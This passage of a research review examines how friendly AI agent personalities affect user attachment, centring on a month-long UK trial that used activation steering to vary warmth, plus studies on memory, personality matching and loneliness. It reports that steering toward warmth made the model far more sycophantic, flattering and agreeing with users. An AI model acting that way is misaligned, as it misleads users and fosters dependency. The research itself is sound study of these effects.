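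The studies were also short. People watched Raffi for about six minutes, had a single session with the film adviser and used each stress-tracker for four days. Dregger and colleagues say their short conversations provide no evidence about long-term effects. A small early advantage could grow as people confide more in an agent they find easy to talk to, or it could disappear once the jokes become familiar. To find out, researchers need to have people use the same agent for weeks and ask them about their bond with it.

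## Does a friendlier agent make people more attached to it over time?

Most researchers studying AI companions question people only once, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, but the trial mainly concerned mental wellbeing. The strongest test of friendliness is the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

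Of the 2,028 adults who signed up for four weeks of conversations with a language model, 1,996 had at least one. They talked to the same version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 reached the last session. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### Turning friendliness up and down

The easiest way to make an agent friendlier is to ask for it in the prompt, but users can override the prompt. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told the model halfway through a conversation to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. These requests shifted models with a prompted personality by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. In a month-long trial with real users, a participant assigned to a cold agent could therefore have made it warm by asking.

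Kirk and colleagues used a method called steering, which held the shift to less than 0.25 points. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next word. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

In this notation, h is the list of activations, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. The new list is h + λv. For example, a toy model with three activations might have h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and v = (0.4, 0.2, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, the new list is (0.4, −0.9, 0.4). With λ = −1, it is (−0.2, −1.2, 0.7), and with λ = 0 nothing changes. The later layers work from the altered numbers, so the reply becomes warmer or colder without any instruction for the user to contradict.

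To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Suppose a woman writes that she is dreading a meeting with her manager. An invented warm reply might be "I get butterflies before hard conversations too. I kept thinking about you last night!" A cold one might be "List three points in advance and raise the most important one first." For each reply r, the training procedure calculates how much adding v changes the probability that the model would write it:

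gain(r) = log [probability of r with v / probability of r without v]

If v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the gains are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. Training adjusts v to increase this difference. At randomly chosen steps, the procedure subtracts v and rewards the cold reply instead, so that adding the vector makes replies warmer and subtracting it makes them colder. The team trained 32 vectors for two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and chose one that strongly changed the larger model's manner while keeping its replies coherent.

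Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but that its strength varies between inputs and it is unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a calibration study in which 297 people rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while ratings of coherence showed no reliable trend. In separate tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model's performance dropped more at −1.5 and 1.5, so the trial used only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive values give the warm versions and negative values the cold ones.

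This was a better manipulation check than most, but the vector changed many things at once. The researchers define relationship-seeking to include personality and humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. Steering towards warmth also made the model more inclined to flatter and agree with users, and its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants who grew fond of a warm version may have responded to its jokes, its expressions of feeling or its agreement with them, and the trial cannot separate these.

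### The month of conversations

Participants were assigned either emotional matters (such as health, careers and relationships) or UK policy, and chose from a menu of 25 topics within that area. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal taken from opinion polls.

Half of the participants had an AI with a memory. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user had said about themselves, what the AI had advised and any details it had given about its own identity. The summaries then went into the prompt for later sessions. For everyone else, each conversation started afresh. People rated the AI's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100 with summaries and 33.0 without. Yet memory did not reliably change how much they liked the AI, and it had little effect on most other outcomes. This may be partly because a warm AI seems to remember more. Among people whose AI had no summaries,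 the warm versions scored 13.2 points higher for apparent memory than the cold ones.

Every Friday, participants rated seven statements about the AI from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Kirk and colleagues combined these ratings into four measures. The links to attachment functions are inferred from the wording.

| Measure | What people rated | Warm versions minus cold | Attachment function |
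|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Separation distress |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood, and that the AI is aware of their thoughts or feelings | +10.3 | None |
| Reliance | Wishing they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions; having used its information or advice | +2.7 | Proximity and safe haven, in part |
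| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | None |

Because participants were assigned to versions at random, there is good evidence that the warm package caused the differences. The evidence is weaker for reliance and self-disclosure, where the differences only just passed the usual 5% threshold after correction for testing several outcomes. The differences are also modest, at a few points. Apart from self-disclosure, which averaged 68.2, the measures averaged between 41.9 and 49.5, slightly on the "disagree" side of the scale.

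The topic of conversation affected reliance and self-disclosure more than the agent's manner did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points and self-disclosure by 6.7 compared with policy debates, and both gaps widened during the month. This is partly to be expected, since a debate about bus fares gives people little reason to confide or take advice.

Only one statement was about separation, and none was about whether the AI gave people the confidence to do other things, so the trial does not meet the four-function standard that Dolan describes. The statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" also may not measure attachment, since a person can be sad when an evening class ends without being attached to the teacher.

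Questions about grief can help distinguish mourning from disappointment. In a study that De Freitas describes, users of the companion app Replika imagined losing their AI companion, a pet, or something else they were fond of, such as a car, a brand or a game character. They expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a pet scored higher for mourning. Sadness at the end of a week of assigned chats could be either feeling, and the Friday survey had no question to tell them apart.

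### Why the friendliest version did not win

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. Researchers call a graph of how an effect changes with the amount of its cause a dose-response curve. Kirk and colleagues fitted one of this form:

Y = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. When λ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the first term doubles, but λ² quadruples and λ³ grows eightfold. The negative terms therefore have little effect at moderate warmth but lower the curve at high warmth. How engaging people found the AI, how much they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future also peaked at λ = 0.5.

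The researchers compare the fall to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. Incoherent replies are an unlikely cause, given the calibration study. The fall also fits the 2024 poll in which most UK adults with an opinion objected to chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, since the strongest version expressed such feelings more. With only five doses tested, the true peak could be well above or below 0.5.

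To see where ordinary products fall on the curve, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score relationship-seeking in replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.39. They say this is closest to 0.5, the dose with the greatest effect, but 0.28 is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0.

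The six extra points of separation distress come from comparing warm versions with cold ones that few companies would sell. A company deciding whether to make an ordinary chatbot friendlier needs a narrower comparison, between λ = 0 or 0.3 and λ = 0.5. It would also have to consider that users could change the manner of only the unsteered model (λ = 0) by asking.

### Liking and wanting

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions and liking them more. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

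By contrast, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The warm versions had an average λ of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the gap between them widened by about 0.9 points a week. If the gap widened steadily and averaged 6.0 points, it was about 4.7 points on the first Friday and 7.4 on the last. Friendliness therefore had most of its effect within a week. The widening was only just statistically significant at the 5% level.

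The overall rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when "finished this week" meant for good rather than until Monday. One explanation, from attachment theory, is that a bond people don't notice day to day can become apparent at separation. Participants may also have been sorry that the study was ending, since it was paid and 93% of them said they had enjoyed it. That could explain a rise in every group, but it doesn't explain well why the rise was bigger with the warm versions, because the study ended for everyone.

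Meanwhile, perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good marriage, in which excitement fades but closeness deepens. Their participants felt less excitement and less closeness, but were sadder to leave.

They interpret the pattern through research on addiction, where a person may come to want a drug more while enjoying it less. Sadness at an ending is an indirect measure of wanting. For a more direct measure, people rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 to 100. After adjusting for their answers before the trial, people who had used warm versions ended 5.8 points higher than those who had used cold ones (interval 3.2 to 8.5). Emotional topics added 7.5 points. Neither effect was reliable a month after a single session.

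Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, put the result more strongly in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, saying that "people actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". But the trial recorded only what people said they would probably do, and did not follow up to see whether they did it. Participants still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones in the last week. On this evidence, people's desire for AI companionship held up while their enjoyment fell slightly, which is much milder than craving something that has stopped being pleasant.

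### Saying goodbye

People may say they are sad because they are asked about it on a questionnaire, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioral test. At the very end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took extra time.

Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye. They had rated their separation distress at 65.6 on average, compared with 35.9 for those who left straight away. This gap is evidence that the distress rating, which looks like the trial's weakest measure, captures something people act on.

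On average, users did not reliably say goodbye more often to the friendly versions than to the cold ones. The rate was highest at λ = 0.5 but was also raised at λ = −1, the coldest setting, and a simple average hides such a pattern. As an invented example, suppose that 48% said goodbye at −1, 38% at −0.5, 52% at 0.5 and 38% at 1. The cold versions would average 43% and the warm ones 45%, although the two moderate versions differ by 14 points. The real curve also bent in more than one place.

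People may have said goodbye to the coldest agent (λ = −1) out of politeness or curiosity, or because they hoped for a kind word. Afterward, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some may have been disappointed that the agent wasn't kinder.

Politeness could explain many of the other goodbyes too, so the single-session group is a useful comparison. The odds of saying goodbye (the probability of doing so divided by the probability of not doing so) were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. The 44% who said goodbye after a month corresponds to odds of 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39, which suggests that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session. Kirk and colleagues write that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month, but the probability was about 1.6 times as high.

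The agent's manner affected goodbyes only in the month-long study, which suggests that the effect takes time to develop. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Although both groups came from the same pool, people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already have been more inclined to say goodbye to it.

### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide bad outcomes for some people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They grouped participants by whether their liking (ratings of engagingness and likeability) and separation distress rose or fell.

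| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. To express how much the warm versions contributed, they used a statistic from epidemiology, the number needed to harm (NNH). It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected:

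NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The odds of this profile were 1.28 times as high with the warm versions as with the cold ones. If 21% of people with a cold version had the profile, that ratio implies 25.4% with a warm version, or about one more person for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy. For a warm version and emotional topics together, which is closest to how people use a companion app, it was 11, roughly a rise from 18% to 27%.

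The estimate of 23 is imprecise. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in risk, and the result for warm versions had a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 (no effect) to about 1.6 (one extra case in 11). The evidence for the combined condition is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

"Dependency" is also a strong word for this profile, which is defined only by the direction of two trends. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 would qualify. Nor does the profile show that liking and wanting generally move in opposite directions. Distress at parting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have had both. Only 23.0% did, so people who grew sadder at parting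 were, if anything, more likely to have grown fonder of the AI.

The extra cases with warm versions may largely reflect novelty wearing off. Ratings of the warm versions started high and had room to fall, while ratings of the cold ones started low and improved. Distress rose for most people anyway, so a fall in liking would often have been enough to put someone in the group whose liking fell as their distress rose.

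### Wellbeing and beliefs about AI

Kirk and colleagues measured participants' emotional and social health before and after the month, using standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction within a month.

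People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). The emotional conversations might have done harm, or the debates might have done good. The second seems more likely, because the policy debaters were better off than the single-session group by 0.09, while people who had emotional conversations were no better or worse off than that group. The published interval for the 0.09 figure is 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations take up time people could have spent on something better for them. As with the farewell, the comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

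People felt 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version of the agent than after talking to a cold one. The lift in mood from the warm versions shrank over the month.

The changes in how people thought about the AI were larger. On a scale from tool to friend, the warm versions scored 14.5 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones, although the average answer stayed nearer to "tool". This view formed within the first week and then barely moved. People who had used warm versions were also 11.0 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious, and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, can feel emotions or pain, and know that they exist. Most participants still doubted all of this. A single session had no reliable effect on belief in AI consciousness, so changing what people believed about AI in general took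 repeated conversations with one agent.

Warmth therefore changed both attachment and beliefs about consciousness, but by different amounts. A scale that combines the two, as the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory does, could overstate or understate the change in attachment.

### Beyond assigned sessions

Participants did not choose their agent, their schedule or, for the most part, how long they talked. An agent can hardly become a safe haven if people cannot turn to it whenever they need comfort, so the trial probably underestimates the bond that the same manner could produce in a companion app. On the other hand, participants had a financial reason to keep going, whereas someone who finds a warm chatbot tiresome can delete it after a day. The model was also small by 2025 standards, and a more capable one might be better company whatever its manner.

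People also seem to warm to an agent not designed as a companion. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, followed 110 users of AI companions who were given a generic chatbot. By the third week, their perceptions of it had come to resemble their perceptions of the companion they already had. Some effects that seem to come from a friendly personality may therefore come from repeated use or from people's prior expectations. This fits the UK trial, in which people slowly came to like the cold versions more.

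A month may be too short to show whether a bond lasts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. The researchers did not assign users to friendlier or colder agents, and the 743 people who did not reply may have differed from those who did.

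## Which traits and which users make the bond stronger?

The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues could not show which features of a friendly manner made people sadder to leave. It also reported averages, and some users probably responded more than others. Other researchers have varied fewer features at a time or compared different kinds of user. Most measured closeness, the feeling of being connected to a partner, after a single conversation. Closeness may be a step towards attachment but is not the same thing.

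### Warm replies and deep questions

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, had 163 people chat with a language model about whatever they liked. One version was relational (warm, empathetic and human-like), one was factual and avoided emotional language, and one kept its default settings. People felt closer to the relational version than to the other two, and saw it as more human and more empathetic. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the chats lasted eight minutes and that the default version scored much like the factual one.

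In Dregger and colleagues' film-adviser experiment, by contrast, friendly jokes had no measurable effect compared with GPT-4o's default manner. This may be because Telari's participants had no task, and someone describing a bad day is more likely to notice whether the chatbot seems interested.

In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked the questions. It either made small talk or asked personal questions from the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly intimate questions. It also replied in either the relational or the factual style. For example, if it asked for a treasured memory and a man described making dumplings with his grandmother, a factual reply might be "Cooking with relatives is a common childhood memory." A relational one might be "What a lovely thing to have. Do you still make them her way?"

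The reply style again made people feel closer to the chatbot, whereas the deeper questions did so only indirectly. Telari and colleagues explain this through perceived responsiveness, the belief that a partner understands you, values what you have said and cares about you. Deep questions led people to reveal more about themselves. Those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

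The researchers tested this chain with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. But they randomly assigned only the questions and the reply style. Participants rated both the chatbot's responsiveness and their closeness to it. Someone who liked the chatbot because it was funny would probably have given high ratings for both, and the researchers would have attributed the closeness to responsiveness.

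Randomly assigning the supportive behaviour gives better evidence. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a supportive or a less supportive partner, whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on the partner's response style but not on whether they thought the partner was human. Responsive behaviour therefore probably does affect people, although a supportive reply could please someone who doesn't feel especially understood.

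### An agent that talks about itself

People can feel closer to a partner even when its answers don't depend on what they say. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students complete a 15-minute online version of the Fast Friends procedure. The partner's answers came from six real people or from a Google language model playing six invented students. All the answers were written in advance, so none could refer to what the participant had just said. People who were told that their partner was an AI still felt about one point closer to it afterwards than before, on a 7-point scale. Exchanging personal answers may create closeness by itself, or people may feel heard even when the partner's answers don't take theirs into account.

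When everyone believed the partner was human, the language model scored higher on closeness than real people did with deep questions, averaging 4.48 against 3.85. With small talk, the humans scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that difference was not reliable. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to self-disclosure. Its deep answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24).

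The correlation between self-disclosure and closeness accounts for about 6% of the variation in closeness, and the researchers did not assign self-disclosure at random. They compared only 12 sets of answers, six from the model and six from people. The model's answers may have been more polished or cheerful as well as more personal. Giving people the same answers with and without the personal details would properly test whether self-disclosure increases closeness.

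The gain also depends on whether users believe they are talking to a human. People felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI than to one labelled as human (3.72 against 4.17), although the partner's answers were the same. They also wrote shorter answers to the partner labelled as an AI, averaging 182 words instead of 198. Users of companion apps normally know they are talking to a machine, so the results for the AI label are a better guide to how they would respond.

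### An agent that remembers

A chatbot might strengthen a bond by recalling earlier conversations. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people talk to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version quoted what the user had said the week before, another paraphrased it, and a third mentioned the previous conversation only in general terms.

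People found the chatbot more engaged in the conversation and more intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased what they had said, but they were no more interested in continuing to use it. People it quoted were also more worried that it was collecting too much information about them, though worry was low in every group. Similarly, in the UK trial, memory did not reliably change how much people liked the AI.

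Both results concern users who had only recently met the agent. Many of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed were distressed that their AI might lose its memory or already had. Memory may therefore matter more for keeping a bond than for starting one, but a three-week experiment about flossing could not detect that.

### Lively and anxious robots

A designer could also try to make an agent appealing by giving it a stronger character. In *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*, Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) first showed 50 people a 15-second video of the robot Nao working as a restaurant greeter. Viewers thought it conscientious, calm and unimaginative. The researchers gave a baseline robot this profile, then made a more extraverted version and a more neurotic one.

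Each of 66 people then did three wellbeing exercises with one of the robots, such as taking turns to name good things in their lives. A language model wrote the robot's lines and a human operator approved them. The baseline robot said it was grateful for the chance to use its organisational skills. The extraverted one spoke enthusiastically about the people it met, and the neurotic one hesitated and said "um".

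| Robot | Overall experience (1 to 7) | Change in mood |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 5.91 | More positive, more energised, more in control |
| Neurotic | 4.88 | More positive, more energised, more in control |
| Baseline | 4.70 | No reliable change |

The experience score combined enjoyment, engagement, rapport, relationship quality and the wish to meet the robot again. The extraverted robot scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the baseline, which is a large difference. However, the baseline was designed to behave like a stereotypical robot, so it was probably easier to outscore than a language model given no instructions.

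Ten of the 23 people who met the neurotic robot described it as human-like, and their mood improved, but they did not rate the experience reliably higher than people did with the baseline. This suggests that an agent can seem more human without being better company. Nobody met a robot more than once, and an anxious manner that was touching for half an hour might become tiresome over a month.

### Do people prefer an agent like themselves?

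An agent's manner may matter less than how well it suits the user. Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about which partners people prefer. The similarity hypothesis is that people prefer partners whose personality resembles their own. The complementarity hypothesis is that they prefer partners who supply what they lack, as when a talkative person gets on well with a good listener.

To support either idea, researchers have to show that people's preferences differ according to their own personality. Showing that extraverts like an extraverted chatbot is not enough, because introverts may like it just as much.

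Nass and colleagues tested whether people respond better to a computer with a personality like their own. They used a standard questionnaire to classify 48 participants as dominant or submissive, then randomly gave half of each type a computer that matched them, assertive or hesitant, and the other half one that did not. Matched participants rated the computer as warmer and more competent, and were more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance. The differences were large, between 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, but each combination of user and computer had only 12 people.

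By contrast, Isbister and Nass (2000) found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. The character's words and posture could each be extraverted or introverted, and people preferred characters whose words and posture agreed. Research on robots is also divided. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which extraverts preferred an introverted robot dog and introverts an extraverted one, and another in which matching a robot's extraversion to the user's improved both performance and satisfaction.

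Zhang and colleagues' own data lean towards complementarity on one outcome. The less extraverted people were, the more the extraverted robot increased their confidence that they could improve their mental health. But only 21 people met that robot, and gaining confidence doesn't show that they liked it. Extraverts may also have gained less because they were already confident.

Later experiments with chatbots have tested similarity one trait at a time. In *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots* (Völkel and Kaya, 2021), 30 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a disagreeable chatbot that recommended films. More agreeable people were keener to talk to the agreeable chatbot again (a correlation of 0.47, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.71). Disagreeable people did not prefer the disagreeable chatbot, which told users they had bad taste. The median wish to use it again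 was 1 out of 5, compared with 4 for each of the other two. Users' personalities can make little difference when nearly everyone dislikes an agent.

Ahmad and colleagues grouped the 263 people who had watched the videos of Raffi by their own extraversion and compared their satisfaction with the two versions. They did not find that people were more satisfied with the version whose extraversion matched their own.

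| Viewers | Number | Extraverted Raffi | Introverted Raffi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 58 | 5.40 | 5.30 | 0.10 |
| In between | 114 | 5.03 | 4.84 | 0.19 |
| Extraverts | 91 | 5.42 | 5.20 | 0.22 |

The similarity hypothesis predicts that introverts will prefer the introverted Raffi. Instead, they slightly preferred the extraverted one, as did the other participants, but none of the three differences was reliable. Participants only watched someone else's conversation, which may not be a fair test of the hypothesis.

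### A chatbot that mirrors its user

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of similarity by letting people talk freely with a language model. In each of its three experiments, about 100 people chatted with two versions of the model, knowing they were talking to an AI. They then rated six statements about each version, on enjoyment, feeling understood, distance, wanting to chat again, similarity and difference. Ratings ran from −2 to 2, and their average was the affiliation score.

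Two of those statements are about whether the AI resembled the user. An AI built to resemble someone should score higher on them even if the person likes it no better, so the score is partly a manipulation check. In the experiment on extraversion, the effect of matching appeared mainly in the answers to these two statements.

That experiment compared an extraverted version with an introverted one. More extraverted people gave the extraverted version higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts showed no such preference for the introverted version (0.02). Castiello and colleagues suggest that introversion is hard to convey in a short chat. This fits Völkel's result, where the introverted stress-tracker did not seem introverted.

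Another of the experiments compared an anxious-sounding version with a calm one. On average, participants much preferred the calm version, by 0.61 to −0.20. Anxious people scored the anxious version higher than calm people did (a correlation of 0.30). But going by the published figures, a person one standard deviation more anxious than average would still be expected to score the calm version about half a point higher than the anxious one. UX Magazine's claim that anxious language "won over anxious people" is misleading, because most of them probably still preferred the calm version.

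In the preregistered third experiment, 64% of people preferred an AI with a personality like their own. People first took a Big Five test, which scored each trait from −2 to 2. One version of the AI received the user's own profile, and the other received the same profile with every sign reversed, so a user's 2 on extraversion became −2.

| Trait | User's score | Mirror version | Inverse version |
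|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.5 | Kind, cooperative | Cold, quarrelsome |
| Conscientiousness | 1.0 | Organised | Careless |
| Neuroticism | −1.0 | Calm | Anxious |
| Openness | 0.5 | Fairly curious | Fairly conventional |
| Extraversion | −0.5 | A little reserved | A little outgoing |

This user would probably prefer the mirror version, but so would almost anyone else. If most people describe themselves as kind and calm, their mirror versions will be pleasant and their inverse versions unpleasant. Consistent with this, the mirror versions wrote far more positive messages than the inverse ones (a difference of one standard deviation) and fewer negative ones. The preference for the mirror was also strongest among agreeable people, whose inverse versions would have been the nastiest.

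A better comparison would give each person two agents, one that mirrors their own personality and one that mirrors another participant's. Both would be about equally pleasant on average, so any preference for the agent that mirrors the user would come from the similarity. Without that control, the overall difference of 0.57 standard deviations cannot be attributed to similarity alone.

The other 36% either preferred their opposite or had no preference, and no trait predicted which people preferred the opposite. A company that matched its chatbot to each user without asking would therefore give a sizeable minority a personality they didn't prefer. UX Magazine discloses that OneReach.ai, whose software ran the experiments, partly funded the research and that one of the researchers advises the company.

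The evidence for matching is weaker than the 64% figure suggests. Nass and colleagues found a clear benefit, but in a small sample. Later studies found a benefit only for some traits and only at one end of the scale, and the agent's pleasant manner may explain much of the newest result. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether matching makes people attached to an agent.

### Neuroticism, openness and anxiety about relationships

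Some people may bond more readily with an agent, whatever its personality. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan's survey of 103 users of Chinese companion apps. Users high in neuroticism or openness to experience reported more intimacy with their chatbot.

In interviews with eight of the users, the two groups seemed to want different things. Worried people valued a partner that never judged them and was always in the same mood. One said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in." Imaginative people enjoyed the conversations as a kind of play and did not need the AI to be real.

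The study's intimacy score combined trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and addiction, by which the researchers mostly meant a daily habit. The average score was fairly low, and trust and habit contributed most to it. A neurotic user could therefore score high by using the agent every night without being attached to it.

The survey included only people who already used a companion app, and each answered once, so it cannot show whether neuroticism makes people bond more easily or whether worried people keep using an app that calms them while others delete it. People high in neuroticism also tend to report stronger feelings in general, which could explain the result. The researchers could have tested for this explanation by asking the same questions about a friend.

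Attachment anxiety is narrower than neuroticism because it concerns fear of abandonment in close relationships. An agent that answers at any hour and never leaves seems well suited to someone with this fear, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues found emotional language in anxious users' chats with ChatGPT, but these users may write that way elsewhere too. Chen and colleagues linked anxiety about the AI to stronger bonds, but the bond may have caused the anxiety. Neither result shows that people who are insecure with partners or friends become more attached to agents.

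### Loneliness and seeing the agent as human

Many users of companion chatbots say they started using them because of loneliness, unmet social needs or a wish for connection, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). This does not show that lonely people then bond more strongly with the chatbots.

Lonely people may be overrepresented among attached users only because they are more likely to try a companion app. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 lonely people try one, compared with 5% of 1,000 people who are not lonely, and that 30% of those who try it in each group become attached. Then 60 lonely people and 15 others become attached. Four in five attached users are lonely, even though lonely users were no more likely than others to become attached.

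The cause could also run the other way, since a person who spends every evening with an agent may see less of their friends. Or something else could cause both. Colin's shifts as a bus driver might keep him from meeting people and leave him awake when only Skipper is available.

Loneliness may also strengthen the bond through anthropomorphism. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* cites research suggesting that people see human qualities in machines partly because they want social connection, and do so more when they are lonely. Lonely people might therefore bond with an agent more easily, because one that seems to have feelings is a more plausible source of comfort. But Ahmad and colleagues cite research that links the same tendency to extraversion, and extraverts usually have plenty of company. Both loneliness and sociability may lead people to treat machines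 as human.

It is hard to tell whether anthropomorphism leads to the bond or follows from it, since Chandra and colleagues found only that the two rose together. Beliefs and values also affect how people respond to the word "AI". Kleinert and colleagues found that people who cared strongly about the welfare of others and of nature felt closer to a partner they thought was human, but not to one they thought was an AI. This result was exploratory and only just statistically significant.

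Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be lonely or neurotic, but they can measure these traits first and then randomly assign the agent, as Kirk and colleagues did with loneliness and five levels of friendliness. If the gap in separation distress between the warm and cold versions were larger among lonely people, that would be good evidence that they respond more strongly to a warm agent. It would not prove that loneliness itself is the cause, because lonely people may also differ in age, health or income. Designers could still use the result to predict which users a warmer agent is most likely to affect.

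## What does attachment do to users, and what happens when the personality changes?

A bond with an agent might comfort someone who has few people to talk to, or it might take up time they could have spent meeting people. Because researchers cannot assign people to be attached, they assign things that might lead to attachment, such as how an agent talks, and then measure participants' well-being. They have also studied what happened when companies changed an agent that people already cared about.

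### Scales for loneliness, dependence and problematic use

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a way of talking and a kind of topic. Some people typed to ChatGPT, which replied in its default manner. Others spoke to it and heard either a neutral voice with a professional manner or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and wording. The topic was a daily personal question (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily impersonal one (such as how history had shaped technology), or anything they liked.

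The researchers measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Range | Average when first measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone or isolated, however much company the person has | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | Contact with family, friends and others | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot, and feeling a need for it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
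| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms health or social life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

The dependence scale comes closest to measuring attachment because it covers separation distress, but it leaves out whether the chatbot gives people the confidence to do other things. Most people scored near the bottom of this scale and the problematic use scale, so the trial mainly shows what happens to people with little or no bond with the chatbot.

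People first answered those two scales after a week of using the chatbot, and the researchers adjusted the final scores for these early answers. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendliness had most of its effect on separation distress within the first week. If the same happened in this study, the adjustment removed much of the effect the researchers were looking for.

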